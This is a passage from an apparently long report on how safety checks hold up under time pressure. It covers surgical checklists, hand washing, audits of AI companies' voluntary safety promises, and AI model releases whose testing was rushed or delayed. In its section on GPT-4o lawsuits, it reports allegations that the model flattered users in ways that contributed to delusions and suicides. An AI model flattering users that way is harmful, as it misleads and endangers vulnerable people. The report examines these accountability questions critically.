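Developers also report that lack of time hurts reviews. In a survey of 226 respondents from companies of many sizes and countries, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing software, making it the most common one. Programmers at four other companies stopped working in pairs near a release, when they most wanted to get more done. Pair programming is a form of continuous review, because one person watches while the other writes, so these teams gave up a check just before their code went into use.

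One large software company tried to protect time for such work. After several weeks of normal development, it stopped all programming and left a period unallocated so that teams could review their work and deal with surprises. Teams with these buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. Unlike the later deadlines in Austin's game, the buffer goes to everyone at once, so nobody has to admit to being late. The case does not show how much of the time went into tests or security, and a manager in a hurry could easily cancel the buffer.

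## Surgical checklists and hand washing as observed in hospitals

A surgical checklist is easier to verify than a code review, because an observer in the room can hear which items the team covers and compare them with the record. Researchers have done this in several countries. Others have used sensors to track hand washing, a smaller safety step, over millions of repetitions.

### Which part teams drop

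More than 90% of the Colorado hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the state's version of the WHO checklist. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports how teams at ten hospitals used it. Operating room staff who had no part in the operation discreetly recorded 854 cases.

Just before the first cut, nearly all teams confirmed that they had the right patient and procedure, but they discussed the anaesthetist's concerns in only 39% of cases, the expected blood loss in 19% and the expected duration in 16%. Teams did the checks before anaesthesia less consistently overall. They covered them with fewer than half of patients, and three hospitals completed them 5% of the time or less.

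Some of these omissions may be harmless. Anaesthetists often see the patient just before the operation in another room, where the observers could not hear them, and a team may see little reason to discuss blood loss before a routine hernia repair. The observers did not record how complex each operation was, so the study cannot separate sensible omissions from careless ones.

For *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019) observed surgical teams at the University Hospital Basel. The teams confirmed nearly every item in 72 time outs but carried out only 7 of 32 sign outs correctly. In the other 25, somebody essential was missing because the surgeon or the nurses had already left, or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere, for example with a patient in recovery.

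*Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022) used figures that twelve hospitals themselves collected for 8,622 operations. The table shows these figures alongside the observations and adds the Copenhagen operations for which Møller and colleagues had both video and records.

| Where and how | What counted | Sign in | Time out | Sign out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
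| Colorado, observers | Team covered the item | Below 50% overall | 16% to 99%, depending on the item | No figure |
| Basel, observers | Team confirmed the item | Not studied | 96% to 100%, depending on the item | 13% to 22%, depending on the item |
| Copenhagen, video | Team held this part | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Copenhagen, records | Record showed this part | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Twelve Swiss hospitals, own figures | At least one item complete | 93% | 94% | 86% |
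| Twelve Swiss hospitals, own figures | Hospital rated this part complete | 87% | 85% | 71% |

Wherever researchers measured all three parts of the checklist, teams skipped the sign out most often. Like the testing that software teams leave until the end of a project, it comes when the main work is finished and the next job is waiting. But the sign out is so short that finding the time is less difficult than keeping everyone in the room and listening. In Copenhagen, an average of 77% of the people present stopped what they were doing for the time out, and 66% for the sign out.

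Basel's sign outs and the figures from the twelve hospitals come from different operations in different years, so the large gap between them does not measure how exaggerated the records are. The twelve hospitals had also volunteered for a programme to improve their use of the checklist, and nobody from outside verified their figures.

Observation can bias results because people may behave better when they know someone is watching. In Basel, team members acknowledged the observers in 21% of cases, and others may have noticed them without mentioning it. This may partly explain why Basel teams introduced themselves in 99% of time outs, compared with 30% in Colorado, where the observers were colleagues working discreetly. The sign out in Basel did not benefit from observation, perhaps because an observer cannot influence a surgeon who has already left.

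The Swiss figures also allow a rough test of time pressure, because they separate emergencies from planned operations. Fridrich and colleagues found that teams used all three parts in about 80% of planned operations and 74% of emergencies, and none in about 1% of planned operations and 3% of emergencies. Emergencies seem to make some difference, but teams left out at least one part in about one in five planned operations too.

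### What counts as done

A small audit in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, shows how much the checklist completion rate depends on how completion is defined. In *Surgical safety checklist compliance* (Gul, Nazir and colleagues, 2022), four medical students watched operations without telling the teams about the audit. They recorded whether the team performed each part of the checklist and, separately, whether anyone read it aloud. The department then held a presentation and gave all staff written instructions, and the students watched again.

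| | Performed, before training (23 operations) | Read aloud, before training | Performed, after training (16 operations) | Read aloud, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in | 65% | 13% | 81% | 13% |
| Time out | 61% | 4% | 75% | 6% |
| Sign out | 35% | 0% | 88% | 6% |

Before the training, teams had done the sign out in either 35% of operations or none, depending on how it was counted. Some staff saw no need to read out checks that they were already performing. A nurse who counts sponges silently can still discover that one is missing, but if she has misread the patient's notes, a silent check gives nobody else the chance to correct her.

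The training seems to have changed what teams did much more than what they said. But there were so few operations that a single case shifts the results by four to six percentage points, and the second round ended within a month of the training. In interviews after that round, every respondent still named lack of awareness and training as an obstacle.

Results in larger studies also vary with what researchers count. Biffl and colleagues cite research at five British hospitals where administrative audits showed that teams used the checklist in 95% of operations. Observers saw active participation in 73% and heard the team share all the information in 55%. Biffl and colleagues also cite Levy and colleagues (2012), who found that records showed 100% completion of the checks before the first cut, although teams had left out most of the individual items or not done them as designed. Levy and colleagues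 studied a children's hospital and blamed the way it had introduced the checklist, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), a summary from a US government patient safety site.

The Copenhagen records show a similar gap for individual items, with team members recorded as introducing themselves in 96% of operations, while the researchers heard introductions in 7%. On the sign-in forms, nurses ticked almost every item in 31 operations. In the other 14, they left most of the anaesthesia items blank, including several that were blank all 14 times. If teams had actually skipped these checks, the blanks would probably vary more from form to form, so the two patterns may partly reflect different habits of filling in the form.

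Records can also understate what people do. In the first round in Rawalpindi, staff documented the checklist in 37% of patients' files but performed the sign in almost twice as often. The University of Gondar Hospital in Ethiopia reported that its teams always used the checklist. However, *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room* (Melekie and Getahun, 2015) found a used checklist in the files of only 112 of 282 patients. Nobody watched the operations, so some teams may have done the checks without the form.

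The Gondar data also include some evidence on time pressure. Teams used the checklist in about 40% of emergency operations and about 40% of planned ones. Among 51 staff who said they did not use it, 45% blamed a lack of training, 22% uncooperative colleagues and 20% a lack of time.

### How a reporting duty produces false records

Whether a form overstates or understates the work may depend on what happens to a person who leaves a box empty. Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, investigated this at a large teaching hospital in Ontario, Canada. They watched 51 operations over 185 hours and asked nurses about the records as they filled them in. The false records came about roughly as follows:

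1. The province required hospitals to report the percentage of operations in which teams performed the checklist. The figure played a part in funding decisions, and nobody audited it.
2. The hospital took its figure from a compliance form in the electronic patient record. What it reported was therefore whether a nurse had ticked the form, which she could do whether or not the team had gone through the checklist.
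3. The hospital wanted every chart to be complete. It treated an empty box as the nurse's error, even when the team had skipped the check.
4. Surgeons generally led the checklist, but nurses had to vouch for it. A nurse could not make a surgeon hold the debriefing (another name for the sign out), and some nurses avoided asking because they expected an unpleasant reply.
5. Long operations often passed from one nurse to another. The last nurse had to go back through the chart to find the debriefing box at the busiest moment, when she could easily forget it. Nurses therefore ticked all the boxes early, while they had the chart open for other reasons.
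6. If a box stayed empty, an error report could arrive three weeks later, sometimes addressed to a nurse who had not been in the room for that check. She could not remember or had never known what happened, and she did not want to question the surgeon, so she ticked "yes".
7. The hospital sent the total to the province, where it became part of the official data on patient safety.

One nurse had ticked every box on the surgical checklist while the team was still anaesthetising the patient. Nurses agreed that "we never do debriefs", yet the debriefing boxes they showed the researchers were always ticked.

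This can happen without anyone wishing patients harm. The nurses knew that they were breaking their profession's rules on records, but leaving the box blank would have brought them a reprimand or extra paperwork, and the patient would still have had no debriefing. The form also had a "no" option, but most nurses did not consider it a realistic choice, and one believed that she could not complete the chart without a "yes". In effect, the hospital required a tick to finish the paperwork but let teams leave the operating room without a debriefing.

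Each correction also removed information that managers needed, because they could have seen from the empty box that a team had skipped its debriefing.

Facey and colleagues suggest placing each part of the form where the nurse will need it in the record, or no longer requiring hospitals to record and report checklist use. The first change would make it less convenient to tick boxes early, but nurses would still have to answer for what surgeons did. The second would remove the reason for false ticks. It would also remove the official figure for checklist use, though that may be a small loss if it is a poor measure of what happens in operations.

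The study covered one hospital, mainly from the nurses' point of view, so it explains how false records arise but does not estimate how common they are. Biffl and colleagues note that nearly all large community hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in 99% to 100% of cases. Some of these hospitals may have used it that often, but the records alone cannot show which ones.

### Hand washing over a shift

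Hospital staff are supposed to clean their hands when they enter and leave a patient's room. This takes seconds but competes with more urgent work all day. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) measured how often 4,157 caregivers at 35 hospitals cleaned their hands, across more than 13.7 million opportunities. It is probably the closest measurement we have of how people treat a small safety step as work mounts up.

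Caregivers wore badges that tracked when they entered and left a room, and sensors on the soap and sanitiser dispensers detected whether they cleaned their hands, as Knowledge at Wharton's *When taking a break could mean life or death* explains. The system counted visits of 20 seconds or more, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Staff knew about the monitoring, so they may have washed their hands more often than they otherwise would.

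Caregivers cleaned their hands at about 43% of opportunities in the first hour of a 12-hour shift and 35% in the last, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015). Using a statistical model, Dai and colleagues estimate that the rate fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by more when the work was more intense.

Caregivers cleaned their hands more often after a longer break between shifts, and the increase was greatest for those who had finished their previous shift with a low rate. Among those who had worked more hours in the past week, the rate fell more during a shift and rose more after a longer break. This suggests that tiredness was part of the cause, since a caregiver who didn't know the rules would be unlikely to learn them on a day off. However, the researchers did not assign workloads or breaks, so other differences between busy and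 quiet weeks may have contributed.

Dai and colleagues estimate that the decline in hand washing over a shift could cause 600,000 extra infections a year in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies the link between hand washing and infections found in a study of Swiss hospitals to the whole United States.

Caregivers missed about 57 of every 100 opportunities to wash their hands in their first hour and 65 in their last. Even if they had stayed as careful all day as they were at the start, they would have missed most of them. Similarly, the Greek doctors skipped recommended questions even without a time limit.

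### Tiredness, workload and deadlines

Tiredness and workload both increase over a long shift, so their effects are hard to separate. Night shifts make this easier because caregivers get more tired while the hospital gets quieter. Moore, Arbogast and colleagues analysed 242 million hand washing opportunities at ten hospitals in *Drastic hourly changes in hand hygiene workload and performance rates*. During the day, the hand washing rate fell from 50% shortly before the shift began to 38% at about 5 p.m. At night, the number of opportunities dropped by about two thirds by 3 a.m., and the hand washing rate rose until the end of the shift.

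The hand-washing rate did not fall at night, as it should have if tiredness were the main cause, so workload seems to matter a great deal. But the sensors could not identify individuals and also counted patients and visitors, so a busy visiting hour could lower the rate even if staff were as careful as before. Katherine Milkman, one of Dai's co-authors, told Knowledge at Wharton that neither the time of day nor the type of shift explained their result. Moore and colleagues reply that Dai and colleagues combined day and night shifts when they looked at hourly changes, which could have hidden a difference between the two.

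A moderate workload may have little effect on hand hygiene. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* analyzed 42,349 opportunities for hand hygiene and found that compliance stayed roughly stable until caregivers faced about 30 opportunities an hour, then fell significantly. The Finnish students who wrote tests under moderate time pressure also kept up their total output. Both results fit the idea that people can absorb some extra pressure before they start to skip tasks.

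None of these caregivers faced a deadline the way a software team does before a release. A tired nurse may skip the sanitiser even when she has plenty of time, and she needs rest. A well-rested team with a fixed release date may still have more tasks than it can finish, and then it needs more time or fewer tasks. The two problems can also occur together. If a team postpones a release by a week but works 12-hour days that week, it gains time for the large tasks it had planned to skip, but it may become more likely to forget the small ones.

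## Audits of AI and software companies' public safety promises

Outsiders can rarely watch an AI company test a model, so anyone checking whether it keeps its safety promises has to rely largely on what it publishes. This makes some promises much easier to audit than others, and companies seem to keep the easily audited ones more often.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. The White House set up no system to monitor what the companies did.

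In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, and answered each one for all 16 companies. They took the indicators from the commitments' wording. For example, one commitment mentions empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children, so it became four indicators.

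The commitment doesn't define an empowered trust and safety team, so the researchers set their own standard. A company passed if it publicly identified a trust and safety team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because they had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and let their teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. Adobe failed because it had described its AI ethics engineering team but gave no clear evidence that it had empowered its trust and safety staff. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, also failed.

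Two researchers independently scored every company. They used only documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
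| Work on risks to society, including privacy and child safety | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

The average company scored 52% (53% in the first version of the paper). OpenAI scored 83% and Apple, the lowest, 13%.

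Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting them. However, the paper gives Palantir a zero in the text but full marks in a detailed table. If the table is right, ten companies scored zero and the average rises to 23%.

### What the scores can hide

A company may score low only because it published little. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence that they had kept their commitments. A company might guard its model weights well but not describe its defences, partly because a description could help a thief, and it would score the same as a company with no defences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published enough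 to pass, so the others could probably reveal more.

A company's score can also depend on how a document is worded. Anthropic failed one indicator because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they limited access to model weights.

Some high scores are just as misleading. Nine companies got credit for marking AI-generated audio and images although they made no models that produce either. Without the four indicators for this promise, the overall average would be about 46%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company did other things that worked against the promise. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

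A company may need to do little to meet a commitment on bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. A year after the first promises, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, or ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. All three passed Wang and colleagues' indicator for including AI systems in their bug bounties.

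The promises also don't explain how the results of red-teaming should affect a model's release, as Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for GovAI. The promises don't say whether senior managers must see the results before they decide, or whether outside experts will get to test the model immediately before its release and not just an earlier version. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still pass all three red-teaming indicators.

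Even an accurate score would not show whether the promise changed a company's behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 42.5%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act before the researchers scored them, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices better matched the commitments. Measuring the effect of signing would require scores from before July 2023 or scores for similar companies that never signed.

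### Promises with a deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as companies less known for advanced AI models, such as Samsung and IBM. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025, so at least four of the 16 signatories still had none ten months after the deadline. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers on safety, reported that Z.ai (which signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai) still had no published framework. The index also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

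Five other signatories in the index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published frameworks and had since updated or expanded them. The Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the voluntary promise may not be the only reason.

Auditors can easily check whether a framework exists, but judging whether it restrains the company is much harder. The index criticises some of these frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to the decision to deploy a model. Such a framework satisfies the promise to publish one, but it doesn't block deployment when a threshold is breached.

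Makers of business software have made a similar promise under the Secure by Design pledge, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched in May 2024. Signatories commit to work towards seven goals within a year of signing. One is to publish a policy that lets outsiders test their products and report vulnerabilities without being sued. Others include getting more customers to install security patches and use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The pledge is voluntary, and the companies report their own progress.

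Anyone can look up whether a company has published a policy on vulnerability reports. The goal for multi-factor authentication is looser because it only requires a measurable increase. A company could report success whether use rises from 10% to 12% of customers or from 10% to 90%. But if the company publishes the figure, outsiders can at least compare it with next year's, which they can't do with a promise to "empower" a team.

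### Grades for nine AI developers

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
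|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

Because the experts judge quality, a company can't earn a good grade just by having a policy, but the grades also depend on the experts' opinions. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential, so it is hard to know what a small change means. The falls from D to F at xAI and DeepSeek are more likely to reflect a real difference than OpenAI's fall from C+ to C.

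A company's score on the index also depends partly on whether it answered the institute's survey, since taking part is one of the indicators. The five companies that answered have the five highest overall scores. Companies that do more safety work may be more willing to answer questions about it, but answering also let them supply evidence that the others kept private. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which shows its position on policy but not whether it keeps its promises.

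The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired Wang and colleagues' method, measures disclosure more directly. Its 100 indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), its capabilities and risks, and how people use it. A company could disclose all of this and still do little to reduce the risks it describes.

### When a company changes its promise

According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some cited conditions that depend on their competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports concern that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

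Companies have a serious argument for making a pledge to pause depend on what rivals do. As in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a company that pauses alone could let a less careful rival take the lead, and the world might be no safer. But the pledge matters most when companies are competing, because a company with no rivals could wait without having pledged to. If the pledge lapses whenever a rival carries on, it may never lead to a pause.

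Policy changes can distort an audit. Suppose a company promises to pause at a certain threshold, then rewrites the policy as it nears that threshold so that it can continue. An auditor who compares the company's conduct with the current policy will find no broken promise, and the company may even score better than a rival that only partly kept a demanding promise. Auditors therefore need to keep old versions of each policy and record what the company removed.

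### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

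1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
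4. **An independent committee of the company's board** receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

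The external auditor is the biggest improvement on the promises of 2023, which left companies to judge whether they had kept them. An auditor with enough access could check the safety work itself as well as the documents. But the auditor's reports go to the company's board, so the public may still learn only what the company chooses to publish.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could make audits more consistent but doesn't track who complies. The White House has also begun to apply some pressure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force (SI stands for super intelligence) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. In effect, this sets a deadline for something very close to the accord's third layer.

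It should be fairly easy to find out which companies have hired an auditor by then, but it will be harder to learn how much the auditors could see and whether anyone delayed a release because of what they found. Developers that choose and pay their own auditors could also favour lenient ones, so an auditor won't be independent just because it is an outside firm.

### Which promises companies keep

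Wang and colleagues' individual indicators are the best way to compare different kinds of promises, because the same companies made all the promises to the same government. The table shows how many of the 16 companies had published enough evidence to pass each indicator.

| Indicator | Companies that passed |
|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing safety practices | 16 |
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
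| Red-team models internally | 7 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Report the results of adversarial testing | 5 |
| Red-team for every type of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information with governments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Effort and commercial incentives seem to explain much of this pattern. All 16 companies passed the first indicator simply by belonging to a consortium set up by a US government agency. Reporting what a model can do helps a company sell it, while reporting on safety evaluations takes more work and may put customers off. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the market already rewards capability reports but offers little for safety reports. Pausing could cost a company far more than any report, and four leading developers have weakened their pledges to do so.

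Promises with a countable output also seem to fare better, though this effect is hard to separate from that of needing few resources. Joining a forum takes few resources and is easy to verify, while empowering a team may take many and is hard to define. The vague promises may also score badly because the researchers had to invent a standard that the companies had never seen. Companies can also meet a countable promise by doing very little, as they did with bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks.

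The evidence that deadlines help companies keep their promises is weaker. At least four companies missed the Seoul deadline by many months, and nobody gave a similar group of companies the same task without a deadline. But the deadline made their lateness visible. The White House promises of 2023 had no deadline, so a company that had done nothing by the end of 2024 could say it was still working on them.

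Outside checks are the hardest feature to assess because few of these promises had any. In 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, direct access to their models for risk assessment. Both were also among the highest scorers, but companies confident in their safety work may be more willing to let others inspect it. The best reason to expect outside checks to matter is that Ontario's unaudited checklist figure was unreliable, even though it was countable and reporting it was compulsory.

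Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a transparency report, for example six months after making a promise, explaining what they did to meet each part of it and whether they changed anything as a result. Anthropic already has a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions. Such reports would make it easier to notice when a company has done nothing, but an auditor would still need access to the company to check whether its account is true.

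## AI releases where checks were cut short, and releases held back

System cards list the tests a developer chose to report, but rarely how long the evaluators had or whether they asked for more time. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from individual cases. In some, employees or plaintiffs say a company rushed or skipped a check, and in others the company delayed or cancelled a model it could have sold.

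### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a self-imposed policy that requires tests for catastrophic risks. Under the scorecard in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI could deploy a model only after rating every such risk "medium" or lower with safeguards in place.

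OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. According to the Post, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. The testers squeezed the evaluations into a week despite complaints from employees. Employees expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

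OpenAI did not dispute that the tests were done in a single week. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She added that it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

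The team had also prepared for the rush. In April its representative warned senior managers that time would be tight, and they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the evaluations and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. With this much preparation, people can do a lot of testing in a week, but they have little time to investigate a surprising result. The team also had to warn the advisers who review the results that they would be short of time.

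OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. The company rated three of the four catastrophic risks low and the fourth, persuasion, borderline medium, so the model passed. External testers worked on the model from early March to late June, past the launch date. The last phase covered a voice mode, and OpenAI had held some features back, so the late testing doesn't prove that it released features before testing them. The good scores also don't show whether a week was long enough, since a hurried test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

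Several lawsuits allege worse behaviour. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled the safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. Other complaints allege that he ordered GPT-4o's launch for 13 May after learning that Google would present its Gemini model the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Florida's suit also claims that OpenAI moved the launch ahead of Google's, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

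These are allegations, and they add little independent evidence about how long the tests lasted. The Lines complaint repeats an employee's remark about the launch party that the Post reported, and the plaintiffs also cite the preparedness team's word "squeezed". The claim about Google's date would be new and important if a court confirmed it, because it would mean that a rival's schedule had determined how long OpenAI tested its model.

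The suits also claim that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic (it flattered and agreed with users) and that this contributed to delusions and suicides. A longer preparedness evaluation might not have prevented this harm. OpenAI was testing for catastrophes, which it defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people, and such a test would be unlikely to check for flattery.

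The employees in this case objected before the deadline, which Austin's developers were afraid to do, but the date did not change. Their objections may still have had some effect, since the company promised more time for the next model.

### From months to days

Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving evaluators only days, sometimes less than a week, to test its most powerful models. Evaluators had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that testing also had fewer resources and was less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the approach "reckless".

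This report concerned a general practice rather than a single launch deadline. The pressure came from the pace of releases, as OpenAI tried to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer rigorously tested for risks such as help with biological weapons.

OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, by using automated tools and testing nearly final models. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework.

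Automation partly justifies shorter testing. If a program can run tests in an afternoon that used to take a specialist a month, a shorter test isn't necessarily a weaker one. Six months for GPT-4 is also a high standard to compare against, because later models may resemble ones the evaluators already know. But automation saves less time on tests with human participants, such as those that measure whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology. Tests of a nearly final model can also miss changes the developer makes before release.

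To check OpenAI's defence, an outsider would need to know which tests the company ran on each model and how much work went into them, because a superficial evaluation can take as many days as an efficient one. Still, OpenAI's promise after GPT-4o to allow more time looks weak, since eight people in the report said it had allowed less.

### A missing report and a bypassed review

In April 2025 OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family of models without a system card. The models outperformed some of OpenAI's existing ones, especially at programming. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reports that a spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get a separate system card.

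OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly without publishing the results, and there is no evidence that a deadline was responsible for the missing report. The company had decided that this release did not need a report, so it did not describe the report as late. An exemption like this can save more time than a shorter test, and it is easier to defend because the company can point to a rule. The rule offers little protection if the company also decides which models count as frontier models.

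Court testimony has described two older cases in which OpenAI models allegedly bypassed an internal review. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

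Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model from a safety review, and she accused him of lying. The fact-checking site Lenz, citing Reuters, cautions that this establishes only what Murati said under oath, since no court has ruled on whether Altman lied.

The testimony is too limited to show what deadline, if any, was behind either case. But it suggests that a company can skip a review without anyone openly cancelling it, either because a partner deploys the model first or because somebody says the review does not apply.

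### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Companies can also relax a safety rule before a release tests it. Anthropic had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The policy is public, so anyone could see the change by comparing the old and new versions.

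Anthropic's reason was about what happens when one developer pauses alone to put safety measures in place. It made a similar argument in June, when it called for the option of a worldwide slowdown. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that such a slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped.

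This is the logic of the race model, and the Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic among the companies that have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Anthropic's chief executive later said that the company first had models of its powerful Mythos class in February, so it removed the old rule at about the time its own models became much better at hacking. That does not prove a connection, because a company may need months to revise such a policy.

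Anthropic held back the Mythos models anyway, and in the autumn it delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals. Critics of the change therefore can't say that a company without a pledge will never pause. The delays also weaken Anthropic's case against acting alone, at least for short pauses. The main difference from the old promise is that Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it is satisfied with its own progress, and nobody can accuse it of breaking a commitment.

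### Releases that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has delayed releases as well as rushed them. In 2025 it was preparing its first model in years that developers could download and run themselves. A company cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, so mistakes are harder to correct than in ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed the release the same day that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2, a large downloadable model. Samaa TV reported that Aidan Clark, the vice president in charge, called OpenAI's model "phenomenal" in its capabilities but said the company needed more time.

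It is hard to tell how much of this delay was about safety. Clark wanted a model the company could be proud of "along every axis", which could include performance, and Kimi K2 reportedly beat GPT-4.1 on several programming benchmarks. The case shows that a rival's launch need not make a company hurry. It may even give the company a reason to wait, if its own model would look disappointing by comparison.

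In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI uses two conditions to decide whether such an ability is "Critical", and a model needs to meet only one of them:

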